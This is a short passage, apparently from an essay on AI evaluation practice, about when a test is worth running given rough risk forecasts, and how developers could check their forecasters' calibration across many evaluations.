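A developer deciding whether to run a test needs to know only whether it is worth more than it costs, not its exact value. If the test in the running example costs 0.02 units, it is worth running at any prior between 1.6% and 33%, so a forecaster who can say only that the risk is between 2% and 30% has still shown that the test is worth running. If the test costs 0.3 units, the range shrinks to between 5.5% and 22%, and the same forecast is too wide to show whether the test is worth running.

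Choosing between several worthwhile tests takes more precision, and the conditional-trees study suggests that small groups of forecasters can't yet provide it. They may be able to tell very informative questions from nearly useless ones, but not to rank the good ones.

Developers can check their forecasts more easily than people forecasting extinction can, because they run many evaluations and usually get the results within weeks. Before each evaluation, staff could write down the probability of each result and how they expect managers to respond to it. After a few dozen evaluations, the developer would know whether results that staff had called 10% likely happened about 10% of the time, and how often managers responded as expected.
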